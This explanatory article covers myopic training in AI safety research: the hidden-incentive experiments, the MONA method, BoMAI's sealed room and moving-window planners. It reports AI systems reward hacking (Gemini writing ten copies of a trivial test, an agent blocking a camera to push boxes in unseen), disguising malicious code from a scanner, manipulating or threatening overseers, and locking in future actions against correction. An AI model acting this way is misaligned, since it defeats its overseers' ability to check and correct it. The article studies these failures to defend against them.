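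Failures were more common with short intervals between copying and with more learners. The learners' own training pushes them towards defection, and short intervals give the copying more chances to act against it. Large populations are more likely to contain an unusually cooperative learner. The starting policies were drawn at random, and under the formula used, the most cooperative of 10 learners should start out cooperating about 82% of the time, and the most cooperative of 1,000 about 96%.

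An obvious explanation is that the copying depends on learners' results over a longer period than their own training does. *Non-myopia stories* illustrates this with a hundred imaginary stamp-collecting programs. Each program's own training updates it every 10 days, and every 50 days an outer loop copies the 50 best over the 50 worst, so a program that invests early can end up among the 50 that are copied.

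To test this explanation by itself, Krueger and colleagues replaced the copying with a second round of REINFORCE that adjusted the policy to raise the total reward over the last T steps. Over T steps, always cooperating earns T/2 − 1 more than always defecting. The difference is −1/2 for one step, 0 for two steps and 4 for ten. The agents cooperated only when T was greater than 1, so a longer scoring period is enough to produce far-sighted behaviour.

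But population-based training caused cooperation even at T = 1, and a longer scoring period can't explain this because the method scored each learner only on its latest reward.

### A good past looks like a good choice

Each reward in this game depends on the learner's current and previous actions, and the same policy usually produced both. If a learner cooperates with probability c, its average reward per step is c/2 − 1/2. A learner that cooperates 90% of the time averages −0.05, and one that cooperates 10% of the time averages −0.45. Someone who compares one reward from each learner will usually prefer the more cooperative one, although its latest action lowered that reward.

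Krueger and colleagues give an example with five agents that copy after every step and do no learning of their own. All five have been cooperating when agent 1 switches to defection. They describe the first two steps below, and the rest follow from the same rules:

| Step | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agents 3 to 5 | Effect of copying the best over the worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defects, 1/2 | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperate, 0 | Agent 2 becomes a defector |
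| 2 | Defects, −1/2 | Defects, 1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | Agent 1 stays a defector |
| 3 | Defects, −1/2 | Defects, −1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | Agent 1 becomes a cooperator |
| 4 | Cooperates, −1 | Defects, −1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | Agent 1 stays a cooperator |
| 5 | Cooperates, 0 | Defects, −1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | Agent 2 becomes a cooperator |

Defection spreads to one neighbour and then dies out. Under the same rules, cooperation wouldn't take hold among five defectors, because the first to cooperate would score −1 and immediately lose its place to a copy of a defector. The learners in the experiment avoided this problem because many of them cooperated fairly often at the start.

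### Q-learning at γ = 0

The correlation between past and present actions can also mislead a single learner with no outer process. Krueger and colleagues showed this with Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action. At γ = 0, each estimate is the average reward that the action has earned so far. The agent took a random action one time in ten and otherwise took the action with the higher estimate.

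If the previous action were equally likely to be either one, defection would earn 0 on average and cooperation −1/2, and the agent would learn to defect. But an agent tends to repeat its previous action, so most of its cooperations follow cooperation and earn 0, while most of its defections follow defection and earn −1/2. Comparing the average reward for each action therefore wrongly credits that action with the effects of the one before it. REINFORCE avoids this mistake because it draws each action independently from the same probability, so whether the agent cooperates now does not depend on whether it cooperated on the previous step.

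In three of five runs, the Q-learning agent cooperated 80% to 90% of the time, and its value estimates for cooperating and defecting both hovered around −0.07. Defecting earns 1/2 after cooperation and −1/2 after defection, so an average of −0.07 means that 43% of defections followed cooperation. Cooperating earns 0 after cooperation and −1 after defection, so the same average means that 7% of cooperations followed defection. The agent must switch from cooperation to defection about as often as it switches back, which requires about 86% cooperation, within the observed range.

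The agent cycles between cooperating and defecting. While it cooperates, its occasional random defections earn high rewards, so its estimate for defection gradually rises. Once that estimate exceeds the one for cooperation, the agent defects repeatedly, earns −1/2 each time, and soon goes back to cooperating.

The first five runs, three of which failed, overstate how common failure is. In a set of 30 runs that included those five, 10 failed. Even these failures depended on a special setup. The researchers gave the agent one invented memory of a defection that earned −1/2, and set the game's first state as if the agent had just cooperated. Without this setup, the agent always learned to defect. The experiment shows that γ = 0 doesn't guarantee short-sighted behaviour, but it gives little evidence of how often such failures happen in practice.

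### Does the cooperation last?

In the cooperative runs, the agent was still cooperating after 50,000 steps, though Krueger and colleagues acknowledge they haven't proved it would continue. Theory suggests that such an agent never settles on a policy. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), Bell, Linsefors and colleagues studied learners of this kind in settings where rewards can depend on the agent's policy as well as its action. They proved that if such a learner settles on a policy, every action it takes must be the best available to an agent following that policy. Against one's past self, defecting always earns 1/2 more, so the only policy it can settle on is constant defection. The theorem assumes that random exploration fades, which it didn't in the experiment, but the agent's continuing loop fits the theorem well.

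Economists have found similar loops between separate Q-learning programs, and they worry that pricing software could keep prices high this way without any agreement. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) shows how two such programs in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma can drift in and out of cooperation together, although neither remembers past moves. *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* (Xu and Zhao, 2024) proves for a class of games including this one that, with rare but continuing exploration, only mutual defection survives in the long run. Reaching that outcome can take extremely long, however, and the time needed rises steeply with the discount factor. In the paper's simulations, cutting the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.01 greatly reduced cooperation, except where defecting gained very little. If the same holds for an agent playing its past self,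 its cooperation would be temporary but could still outlast any test.

Both papers also point to a way to remove the loop, which is to have the program update its estimates for all actions at every step, using what each would have earned against the opponent's actual move. An agent playing its past self could do the same, treating its previous action as the opponent's move, and would find that defection earns 1/2 more every time. This requires knowing what the action it didn't take would have earned, which is easy in a game with four payoffs but hard in almost any other setting.

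### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues' remedy is to stop learners from benefiting from their earlier actions. In context swapping, several learners train in separate copies of the environment and move to the next copy after every step, so the benefit of a learner's cooperation goes to the next learner to arrive in that copy.

Suppose one of ten learners defects while the others cooperate. The defector enters a copy of the environment where another learner has just cooperated, so it earns 1/2. The learner that follows it earns −1, and the rest earn 0. Population-based training then copies the defector and discards the learner that earned −1, so cooperation gives a learner no advantage over its rivals. If there are more copies of the environment than steps between training's copying rounds, no learner returns to the same environment before the next round.

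This reduced cooperation nearly to the level of plain learners in both tests, and no Q-learning run ended up mostly cooperating. The exception was a population of ten that copied after every step, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time. The paper doesn't explain why, but with so few learners copying so often, a cooperative policy might sometimes take over by luck.

### The simulated news site

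The recommendation experiment is closer to a real product, though still very crude. It has ten types of reader and ten types of article. Seeing an article makes readers more interested in its type, and readers who like what they see come back more often. A small neural network learns to predict clicks, and its predictions decide which article goes on top. The readers change under any training method, so the experiment tests whether population-based training makes them change more.

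With 20 learners and copying based on accuracy every ten steps, the networks became accurate sooner, and readers' interests shifted faster and further than without copying. The mix of readers also changed faster, typically leaving only one type after a few hundred steps.

Population-based training caused more drift than plain training only at accuracies above 60%, and below that level it caused less. Krueger and colleagues take this to mean that only fairly strong learners can exploit the incentive. The drift could also partly explain the higher accuracy, because a site whose readers are all alike is easier to predict. The pattern also depended on starting with a roughly even mix of readers, and on that mix changing faster than individual readers' interests.

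Context swapping mainly made learning worse here when used without population-based training, and had no clear effect on the drift when combined with it. The copies of the site soon have different readers, so a learner that moves between them keeps facing a new task. The method needs copies that stay similar, which rules out most situations where an agent has a large effect on its surroundings.

### Language models

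We shouldn't expect these results to transfer directly to language models, which train differently and can reason about the game. *Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test*, a later post associated with the paper, proposes two ways to run the test on them but reports no results. One is to describe the game in a prompt, but the result could depend on the wording, and a model that cooperates might just be imitating far-sighted people in its training data. The other, which the post considers more straightforward, is to train the model on the game at γ = 0 and see whether it still cooperates. The post says cooperation would then be fairly strong evidence that the model is dangerous, but warns that a capable model might recognise the test because the original paper is probably in its training data.

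The closest experiment has a model play against copies of itself instead of its past self. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* describes reinforcement learning on Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. The researchers sampled 16 answers to each prompt, scored each by its expected average result against the others, and reinforced those that scored above the group's average. A defector always does better than a cooperator against the same group, so this training favours defection, much as REINFORCE does. Kimi called cooperation with a copy irrational in none of 20 attempts before training and in 18 of 20 afterwards.

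The experiment suggests that comparing answers within a group protects against the correlation mechanism. It also shows that correlation can matter through a model's own reasoning. In a sample from the start of training, Kimi cooperated because it reasoned that its copy would make the same choice. A language model could apply the same argument to its past self, however myopic its training. *Open Problems with Myopia* raises this concern with its button example.

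### Outer loops in present-day development

*Scheming AIs*, a 2023 report by Joe Carlsmith, draws on the experiments to warn more generally that training can give a model an incentive to perform well over a longer period than an episode in the intuitive sense, such as one game or conversation. Developers of language models rarely describe their work as population-based training, but they do keep some versions of a model and discard others. Whether this makes models more far-sighted is conjecture, but the experiments suggest that it could if a version's early actions affect its own later scores and the developer uses those scores to choose which versions to keep.

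Choosing between checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training, usually doesn't meet the first condition. On a fixed list of test questions, one answer doesn't change the next question, so a checkpoint gains nothing by accepting a lower score now to try to raise later ones. If each checkpoint instead works on one long project, its early work affects its later scores, but only until the trial ends.

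Tuning on user metrics fits the conditions better. Suppose a company gives two versions of an assistant to separate groups of users for a month and keeps the one with more activity in the last week. A version that spent the first three weeks making its users dependent on it would have an advantage, even if its replies were scored one at a time in training. Reassigning users at random every day would work rather like context swapping, but it would also hide benefits the company wants to measure, such as users gradually learning to do more with the product.

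Training on earlier outputs could bring in the correlation mechanism. A coding assistant that writes tidy code in March will have easier work in April, so its April scores will partly reflect what it did in March. If the developer compares several answers to the same April request, this advantage cancels out because all the answers start from the same code. The advantage remains if the developer compares the average scores of two assistants that have each been maintaining their own project. The same would apply to a model trained with MONA, because MONA limits the reward for each action but not how the developer later chooses between finished models.

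These pressures are probably much weaker than in the experiments, where failures needed large populations and frequent copying. A company that picks one of a few versions every few months exerts far less selection than a program that copies the best of 1,000 learners after every step. But companies select for more than test scores. *Fitness-Seekers*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, argues that choosing which models to deploy could favour a model that wants to be deployed and will give up reward to achieve it. Discarding models that misbehave visibly might then leave the ones that are better at waiting. Redwood Research has no experiment to support this argument.

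## Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval: MONA

Training at γ = 0 gives an agent little reason to do work whose benefits come later, which makes it safer but also much less useful. MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval), a method from Google DeepMind, keeps the short training horizon and tries to recover the usefulness. The agent optimizes only the immediate reward for each action, but that reward includes an overseer's forecast of how much the action will help later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *MONA* and test it in three small environments.

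Under ordinary training, the software agent that chooses a database on Monday might get its reward on Friday, when the project works or doesn't, and training would pass some of the credit back to Monday's choice. Under MONA, an engineer looks at the choice on Monday and rates how well it will serve the project. That rating doesn't change if the database causes trouble on Thursday.

### Single-step and multi-step reward hacking

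Reward hacking means getting high reward in a way the designer did not intend. Farquhar and colleagues call it single-step when one undesired action earns high reward, as when a chatbot tells users what they want to hear. In multi-step reward hacking, the agent follows an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps together to earn a high total reward.

Suppose the warehouse robot earns one point for each parcel it scans at the loading bay, and a camera there catches repeat scans. Scanning an empty box to get a point is a single-step hack. Parking a crate in front of the camera and then scanning one parcel fifty times is a multi-step hack, because moving the crate earns nothing itself but stops the camera from catching the repeats.

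Multi-step hacks are usually harder to catch than single-step ones. There are many more sequences of actions than single actions, early steps can spoil the evidence an overseer needs to judge later ones, and a long sequence can lead to situations nobody has seen before. In move 37 of its second game against Lee Sedol in 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo made a play that top players took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. People could know that the move helped without understanding it, because the rules of Go define winning exactly. When the reward is flawed, a baffling strategy with a high score could be brilliant or exploiting the flaw, and the overseer may be unable to tell which.

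Developers mostly deal with reward hacking by noticing it and changing the reward, which fails if nobody notices. MONA is instead meant to keep the agent from learning any strategy, good or bad, that the overseer can't follow. It doesn't prevent single-step hacks, which Farquhar and colleagues expect to be easier to catch by other means.

### Three training objectives

Let r_i be the environment's reward at step i, A_i the overseer's approval of the action at that step, and T the last step of the episode. Ordinary training scores the action at step i by the usual discounted sum,

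r_i + γr_(i+1) + γ²r_(i+2) + … + γ^(T−i) r_T.

The terms after the first let an agent discover that a dull early action leads to a large late reward, even if no human knows why it does. MONA drops them all and adds the approval:

r_i + A_i.

A_i is the non-myopic approval, which the overseer gives without seeing the outcome. It can come from a person, a language model, a hand-written formula or a long research project.

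Between the two lies an M-step version, which counts M later rewards and then a single approval:

r_i + γr_(i+1) + … + γ^M r_(i+M) + A_(i+M+1).

Unlike discounting, this sets a fixed cut-off at the end of the M-step window. (In this formula, M = 0 comes closest to plain MONA. The experiments count the current step too, so there MONA has a horizon of 1.)

Rewards beyond the cut-off can still have some indirect effect on an action. An action gets credit for only the next M rewards, but those rewards also depend on the agent's later actions, which training shaped using windows that end later. Farquhar and colleagues expect this to be more benign than ordinary training but say its effects are hard to predict.

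A longer window doesn't always raise the total reward either. Suppose one path gives rewards of 1, then −10, then 100, and another gives −1, then 10, then −100. An agent that counts only the first step takes the first path and totals 91. An agent that counts two steps compares −9 with 9, takes the second path and totals −91. The paper has an example with the same totals. It shows why nobody can prove in general that shortening the window lowers the total reward or rules out a given hack. A short-sighted agent can also stumble into a hack whose early steps happen to be rewarded.

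MONA shortens only one of the three horizons, the training horizon. The agent may still look many steps ahead to work out what the overseer will approve, and the approved plans may run for months.

### Which later rewards the agent has an incentive to control

Farquhar and colleagues prove a theorem about incentives using a causal influence diagram, which has an arrow from each cause to its effects. An agent has an incentive to control a quantity if it could score higher by setting that quantity directly. It can have this incentive exactly when the diagram contains a path of arrows from the agent's action, through the quantity, to a reward that the objective counts.

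Under ordinary training, the action at step i affects the state s_i and, through it, every later state in the episode. Each of these states affects a reward that counts, so the agent has an incentive to control every state and reward from step i to step T. Under MONA, only the reward r_i and the approval A_i count toward the score for this action. The action affects both through s_i, so the agent has an incentive to control s_i, r_i and A_i. Later states affect only later rewards, which don't count toward this score, so the agent has no incentive to control either.

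In the warehouse, parking the crate in front of the camera increases the robot's reward only through later scans, so a robot trained with MONA would do it only if the overseer approved of moving the crate.

The proof takes only a few lines because it relies mostly on the diagram, which has no arrow from later states to A_i. If the overseer waits to see what happens before giving approval, that arrow appears and the incentive returns. Under the theorem, the agent still has an incentive to control A_i itself, for instance by making an action look more useful than it is. The theorem also describes only what training rewards, so it doesn't cover goals that a model picked up in some other way, or a developer's later choice between finished models.

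### Gemini writes its own tests

In the main experiment, Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash solved short programming problems in two steps. It first wrote ten tests, each with an input and the expected output, and another copy of Gemini rated whether they were valid and correct. The rating ignored how much of the problem the tests covered. The model then wrote code, and its reward was the share of its own tests that the code passed, minus 0.002 per character. The test rating counted a tenth as much as the code reward.

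MONA and ordinary training both used these rewards. The only difference was that ordinary training also credited the test-writing step with the reward for the code.

Suppose the model can write ten varied tests, of which its code passes eight, or ten copies of a trivial test, which its code always passes. All the tests are valid. Ignoring the penalty for length, and with no discounting, the test-writing step gets these scores:

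| Tests | Ordinary training | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Ten varied tests | 0.1 + 0.8 = 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Ten copies of a trivial test | 0.1 + 1 = 1.1 | 0.1 |

Ordinary training did produce the trivial tests. After about 500 training steps, the model was asked for a program that sorts a list. It wrote the same test ten times, using the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order, and its code returned the list unchanged. The MONA model called Python's sorting function, which is correct but eight characters longer, a difference of 0.016 in reward.

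Across ten runs of each method, models given ordinary training earned more of the reward they were trained on than models trained with MONA, but they wrote worse code, which did badly on separate, high-quality tests that the models never saw. Models trained with both methods tried multi-step hacks during training, so MONA's advantage wasn't just due to luck in what the models explored.

As the table shows, though, MONA gave no reward for thorough tests. It only removed the reason to abandon them. The model presumably kept writing fairly varied tests because it already tended to. If it had started out writing cursory tests, this reward would not have improved them. The researchers had also told the model that it was a bad programmer, because otherwise it was too good at these problems for training to help.

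The model could still hack the reward in a single step by writing code that listed the ten inputs from its tests and returned the expected output for each. MONA does not prevent this, although the penalty for long code made it less rewarding.

In another two-step experiment, ordinary training produced loan decisions that depended on the applicant's nationality, despite a monitor meant to prevent this, while MONA's did not. The researchers also built an auction game in which they expected ordinary training to teach two bidders to take turns winning at very low prices. The bidders tried this but never settled on it, and ended up bidding much as they did under MONA. The two successful language experiments therefore come from settings chosen because hacking appears in them, so they don't show how often it would appear elsewhere.

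### The camera and the two boxes

The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a 4×4 grid with two boxes and a hole in one corner. The agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per step. A camera points at the hole, and the episode ends when a box goes in on camera, so the designer expects the agent to deliver one box. But the agent can block the camera's view with one box, push the other in unseen, and then push in the first. If the intended route takes six steps and this hack takes fifteen, the intended route earns 0.94 and the hack earns 1.85.

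The researchers set the approval for each step to the value of the state it leads to, calculated for a planner that delivers one box and stops. An agent six steps from finishing gets 0.95 for a step in the right direction, which leaves five steps, and 0.93 for a step in the wrong direction, which leaves seven.

With this approval and a horizon of one step, the agent delivered one box as intended. As the researchers lengthened the horizon, the agent increasingly blocked the camera, because the horizon now included the reward for the second box.

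They then added random noise to the approval to imitate a worse overseer. In one test the noise had a standard deviation of 0.9, far larger than a difference of 0.02 between neighbouring squares. An agent with a one-step horizon then often failed at the task. A longer horizon helped because it could include the real reward for delivering a box. Even with a lot of noise, some intermediate horizons gave good performance without hacking.

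That safe range depends on how many steps the hack takes. In a version with four partly see-through boxes, the agent needed one, two or three of them to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the longer the horizon could be before hacking appeared. A developer who can't detect hacks won't know how many steps the shortest one takes, and can't find the safe range by trial and error. Farquhar and colleagues recommend a conservative estimate.

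The researchers also tried giving no approval. The agent then needed a longer horizon to solve the task, but it hacked less than with very noisy approval, so a poor overseer can be less safe than no overseer.

In a further test, a neural network that always hacked unlearned the hack when trained with MONA. It learned the intended behaviour in about as many steps as a fresh network needed. MONA therefore works by changing what training rewards, and can succeed even after the agent has discovered the hack.

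### When approval depends on outcomes

Basing approval on what actually happens avoids the difficulty of forecasting, but it can bring back the hacking. Farquhar and colleagues tried a cautious version of this in the loan task. They let a frozen copy of the model finish each episode from the agent's first step, and used the result as the approval for that step. Because the copy was frozen, it couldn't learn a scheme together with the agent. The hacking still came back, because the agent learned to write summaries that led the frozen copy to the decisions that scored well.

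The same would probably happen with the programming problems. If approval for a set of tests depended on how much of a frozen model's code passed them, trivial tests would get the highest approval.

The paper arranges possible sources of approval in six steps, from the safest to the least safe:

| Source of approval | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The overseer predicts how the action would help if the overseer finished the task | Rules out any plan that the overseer couldn't carry out |
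| The overseer predicts how the action would help if the agent carried on | The overseer can misjudge the action |
| A stronger predictor makes the forecast, such as a prediction market or a research team | It may foresee a successful hack and rate it highly without saying why |
| The overseer finishes the task, in a simulator or for real, and scores the result | The agent can steer the overseer into completing a hack |
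| The agent finishes the task in a simulator | Allows any hack that works in the simulator |
| The agent finishes the task for real | Same as ordinary training |

Farquhar and colleagues expect the second option to be the right choice in many cases because judging a plan is easier than making one. They used it in the two language experiments. The frozen copy falls under the fourth option. In the prediction market, traders who bet on the agent's final reward profit from spotting a hack and have no reason to report it, so the overseer would be rewarding a strategy that nobody had explained.

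### A learned overseer

In the grid, the approval came from a planner that already knew the intended solution, but real overseers have to learn what to approve. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, re-ran the grid experiments that use exact planning, checked the neural-network results against the data DeepMind released, and tried several learned overseers.

| Training | Hacking | Intended behaviour | Training steps |
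|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% | About 1 million |
| MONA with perfect approval | 0% | 99.9% | About 1 million |
| MONA with the best learned overseer | 0% | 11.9% | 1,536 |

The figures for ordinary training and perfect approval come from the released data, so they confirm DeepMind's findings but don't independently replicate them. The learned overseer's result comes from one short run, in which the agent didn't hack but rarely did anything useful. Its average true return was −0.363, not far above the −0.5 that an agent gets for wandering until the 50-step limit. As Heath acknowledges, an agent that fails at everything has no chance to hack, and longer training might bring back either competence or hacking.

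This overseer consisted of two small models, one predicting whether the agent would do the task as intended and the other whether it would hack, and its approval was the difference between their predictions. Training the second model requires labelled hacks, which a real overseer might lack because MONA is meant for cases where nobody can recognise hacks.

### Ngo's objection

The AI researcher Richard Ngo had argued in 2020 that short-sighted training gives little protection, because approval can reward bad plans too. Part of his argument is mathematical. Take any approval function and give an ordinary agent this reward instead:

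R = (approval of this action) − γ × (approval of the best next action).

The approvals are then exactly the long-term values that an ordinary agent would learn from R. Suppose γ = 0.9 and an overseer gives the warehouse robot an approval of 9 for driving to the charger, because the robot can then make a delivery worth 10. The equivalent reward for charging is 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0. An ordinary robot that earns 0 for charging and 10 for the delivery will also learn to charge, and both robots benefit from being able to foresee the delivery. Training on approval can therefore encourage the same long-range planning as training on outcomes.

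The MONA paper proves a closely related theorem that MONA finds an optimal policy if the approval equals the value of the best possible policy. Farquhar and colleagues offer this as proof that MONA can be competitive, but the policy is optimal for the environment's own reward, which in the camera grid means blocking the camera. MONA avoided the hack there only because its approval came from a planner whose goal was to put one box in the hole.

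Ngo also doubted that short-sighted training stops an agent from manipulating its supervisor. He imagined an agent that writes a bestselling novel one paragraph at a time and plans to fill it with propaganda for AI. To judge the opening paragraph, the supervisor predicts the rest of the book, is swayed by the propaganda in the prediction, and rates the opening more highly. Ngo argued that if the supervisor's predictions were too vague for this to happen, they would probably also be too vague to train an agent to build a rocket, because the supervisor must know months ahead which bolts the design will need.

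Rohin Shah, later MONA's senior author, accepted at the time that short-sighted training does not necessarily produce short-sighted thinking, and that having to predict consequences is a real handicap. He defended approval as safer when the overseer makes mistakes. With an ordinary reward, training searches for whatever earns the most over the whole episode, so a small error in the reward can make a catastrophic plan score best. A small error in approval is much less likely to do this. For example, an agent that set out to seize power to collect more berries would need approval for steps that the overseer could see were wrong.

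Shah's point holds for plans with steps that look wrong or pointless. It is weaker for plans in which every step looks sensible, and the MONA paper concedes that the method gives no guarantee against them. How common such plans are probably depends on how closely approval follows real outcomes, because an overseer who could forecast a flawed reward almost perfectly would also approve the hack. The experiments can't settle the disagreement because their overseers either checked something simple, such as whether a test was correct, or already knew the solution. None had to judge a step in a long and unfamiliar project.

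### The cost, and use since 2025

Farquhar and colleagues expect MONA to earn less measured reward than ordinary training almost by definition, because it doesn't maximise total reward. MONA can still exceed human performance. They prove that if the approval equals the value of following an expert's policy, the trained agent does at least as well as the expert, because it can choose a better action at each step. But a move like AlphaGo's move 37 would be difficult or impossible to learn, because no overseer would have approved it in advance.

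The overseer also needs steps small enough to judge. A step might be one reply in a conversation or one request to a website. A more capable agent can do more harm in one step, so steps must shrink as agents improve, and someone has to rate each one.

The researchers thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of early 2025 and advised better monitoring first, except when a developer can't accept even rare hidden failures and doesn't trust the monitor to catch them all. In their example, an agent being trained to make money online discovers phishing. A scanner catches its malicious code, but if the developer also trains the agent against the scanner, ordinary training may teach it to disguise the code. They compare this to a weak antibiotic, which leaves resistant bacteria alive. A MONA agent would gain nothing from the disguise unless the overseer thought it useful.

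Companies already train chatbots on ratings of single replies, which is close to MONA with each reply as one step. MONA differs most from ordinary training for agents that work through many steps towards a result that a computer can check, where ordinary training has produced the fastest progress. A developer who adopted MONA there would have to replace an easy and accurate check of the result with a forecast of how useful each step will be, which takes much more effort to produce.

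That may be why there is little sign of anyone using MONA. Google DeepMind (2025) included it in its safety plans that April, as a way to keep an AI system's long-term planning understandable to humans. Farquhar and colleagues published the paper at ICML the same year. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), lists MONA among the remedies for deception by AI agents. But no one appears to have published a test on a language model larger than Gemini 1.5 Flash, or on language tasks of more than two steps.

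Such a test would be more informative now that agents handle much longer tasks. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) concludes that standard changes to how agents explore and assign credit may not be enough to stop hacking. MONA changes credit assignment much more drastically, by passing no reward back to earlier steps.

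## An agent sealed inside one episode, and goals that outlast it

MONA relies on an overseer who judges each step without seeing its results. Another way to keep an agent short-sighted is to seal it off from the outside world until it has received the last reward of the episode. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) introduces such an agent, Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), and proves that, under two assumptions, it eventually has no reason to influence anything outside its sealed room. Few safety proposals offer such a strong guarantee, but it applies to an idealised agent that maximises exactly the objective its designers wrote down, which a trained network may not do.

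### The sealed room

BoMAI runs on a computer in a locked room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. An episode has a fixed number of these exchanges. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the computer fills the rest of the episode with blank replies and rewards of 0 before the door opens. The next episode starts only when an operator is back inside with the door locked.

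No information should leave the room while the door is closed, so BoMAI can affect the outside world only through what the operator does after leaving. By then the episode's rewards are final, and gaining money or political power can't raise them. Even a BoMAI that knew how to take over the world would earn no extra reward by doing it.

BoMAI uses a huge collection of world-models, each a program that predicts the operator's replies and rewards. It gives every model a starting weight and adjusts the weights as it gathers evidence. At the start of each episode, it picks the most probable model and works out which actions would earn the most reward in that episode. Sometimes a human mentor chooses the actions for a whole episode instead. This happens more often when BoMAI expects to learn a lot from it, so it becomes rare as there is less left to learn. Cohen and colleagues proved that BoMAI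 eventually earns at least as much reward per episode as the mentor would.

### A loophole in the computer's memory

The walls are not enough, because BoMAI has to learn where its rewards come from. It could learn a world-model in which the reward is the number the operator types, or one in which the reward is the number held in a certain memory cell in the computer. Both models predict every reward perfectly as long as nobody tampers with the memory. But an agent that believed the second model might try to trick the operator into starting something outside that would later change the cell.

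Cohen and colleagues call a world-model benign if its rewards don't depend on outside events that the agent's actions in the same episode caused. To favour benign models, they penalise memory use during an episode. Models can use unlimited memory between episodes, but each cell a model needs during an episode multiplies its starting weight by β, a number between 0 and 1. At β = 0.1, a model that needs three extra cells starts with a thousandth of the weight. A model that tracks only the room during an episode should need less memory than one that also tracks the world outside.

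The theorem states that as β approaches 0, the probability that BoMAI uses only benign models from some episode onward approaches 1. It relies on two main assumptions, and also on nobody having tampered with the computer:

- **Prior support.** The true description of the world is among BoMAI's models, and the mentor's true way of acting is among the ones it considers.
- **Space requirements.** Any model that is accurate enough but not benign needs more memory during an episode than the true model does.

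The proof has three steps:

1. The true model has some weight from the start, so the model BoMAI picks eventually predicts the results of its own behaviour almost perfectly.
2. Luck can favour the wrong models only so far. The probability that the evidence keeps favouring the memory-hungry models over the truth by a factor of 1,000 is at most 1 in 1,000. A small enough β gives the truth a bigger head start than that, so BoMAI almost certainly stops picking models that need more memory than the truth.
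3. By the second assumption, every accurate model that isn't benign needs more memory than the truth. The model BoMAI picks is accurate and doesn't, so it must be benign.

Nobody can run BoMAI, because of the first assumption. To be sure of including a correct model, its collection must contain a program that simulates the entire world, and BoMAI would have to run that program alongside countless others. A practical version would use a small set of models, probably all somewhat wrong, and the proof would no longer apply.

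The second assumption is easier to doubt. Cohen and colleagues support it with data from a public leaderboard, where the better learning programs used more memory in larger environments. This makes the assumption plausible, but the proof requires it to hold for every accurate model, so one compact exception could invalidate the proof.

The theorem also doesn't establish when BoMAI becomes safe. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that it should learn early on that opening the door ends its rewards, well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. Checking a particular BoMAI would also be hard, because its world-model may contain nothing that people would recognise as a description of the world, as Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) note in the journal version, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*.

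Even a BoMAI with a benign model may not be honest, because it gains from any answer that convinces the operator, even a wrong one. Cohen and colleagues suggest using the next episode to ask for the best argument against that answer. BoMAI could also threaten to cause harm outside unless the operator gives it a high reward, and since it doesn't care about the outside world, it has no reason to call off the threat. They reply that BoMAI can cause harm only through the operator, who can respond by doing nothing once outside. That works only if the operator realises there is something to avoid.

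### A planner with a moving window

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) proposes a short-sighted agent that needs no sealed room. At every step, the agent builds a simulated world that starts from the current situation and ends after N steps, works out the best plan there, and carries out only the plan's first action in the real world. It can run indefinitely and use any learned model, so it would be much easier to build than BoMAI.

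Holtman lists three benefits. The agent never acts for a benefit that arrives only after more than N steps, which makes its actions easier to interpret. Mistakes in how its reward function values the far future do no immediate harm. And if people ever had to fight the agent, they could exploit its short-sightedness.

Unlike the end of BoMAI's episode, Holtman's cut-off moves forward with every step. It therefore limits how long each investment can take to recoup the reward spent on it, but not how much the agent accumulates. Suppose the warehouse robot can buy one extra computer per step, and each purchase reduces its reward by 5 once and then adds 1 at every later step. With a 50-step window, every purchase adds more reward than it takes away, so the robot owns 1,000 computers after 1,000 steps. If its rewards instead end for good at step 50, it buys its last computer at step 44.

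### Plans that change as the window moves

A moving window can also make an agent abandon its own plans. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives an example in which an agent can collect a reward once, at any time. The reward is 1/2 at step 1, 2/3 at step 2, 3/4 at step 3 and so on.

| Rewards the agent counts | Plan at step 1 | What it does | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| This step and the next | Collect at step 2 | Postpones forever | 0 |
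| Every step up to step 10 | Collect at step 10 | Collects at step 10 | 0.91 |
| All steps, with γ = 0.9 | Collect at step 3 | Collects at step 3 | 0.75 |

The agent with the two-step window decides at step 1 to wait for 2/3. At step 2 it can see the 3/4, so it waits again, and it never collects anything.

Lattimore and Hutter proved that an agent's plans stay consistent exactly when the weights it gives to the remaining rewards keep the same proportions as time passes. With a fixed end at step 10, rewards up to step 10 always have a weight of 1 and later ones 0. With exponential discounting, each passing step multiplies all the remaining weights by the same number, 1/γ. The two-step window fails the condition because the reward at step 3 has no weight at step 1 and full weight at step 2. Among rules that depend only on the delay, exponential discounting is the only consistent one, which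 is why hyperbolic discounting can lead to preference reversals. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) gives its agents a fixed lifetime to avoid inconsistent plans, but designers then have to choose that lifetime in advance.

An agent that foresees its own changes of mind may want to restrict what it can do later. Suppose the two-step agent expects to keep postponing. Its best option at step 1 is then to collect 1/2 immediately. A lock that forced it to collect at step 2 would get it 2/3, so the lock is worth up to 1/6 to it. For a software agent, the lock could be a scheduled script or a change to its own settings. Developers would not want to give an agent a reason to make its future actions uncorrectable, particularly if they shortened its horizon to keep it under control.

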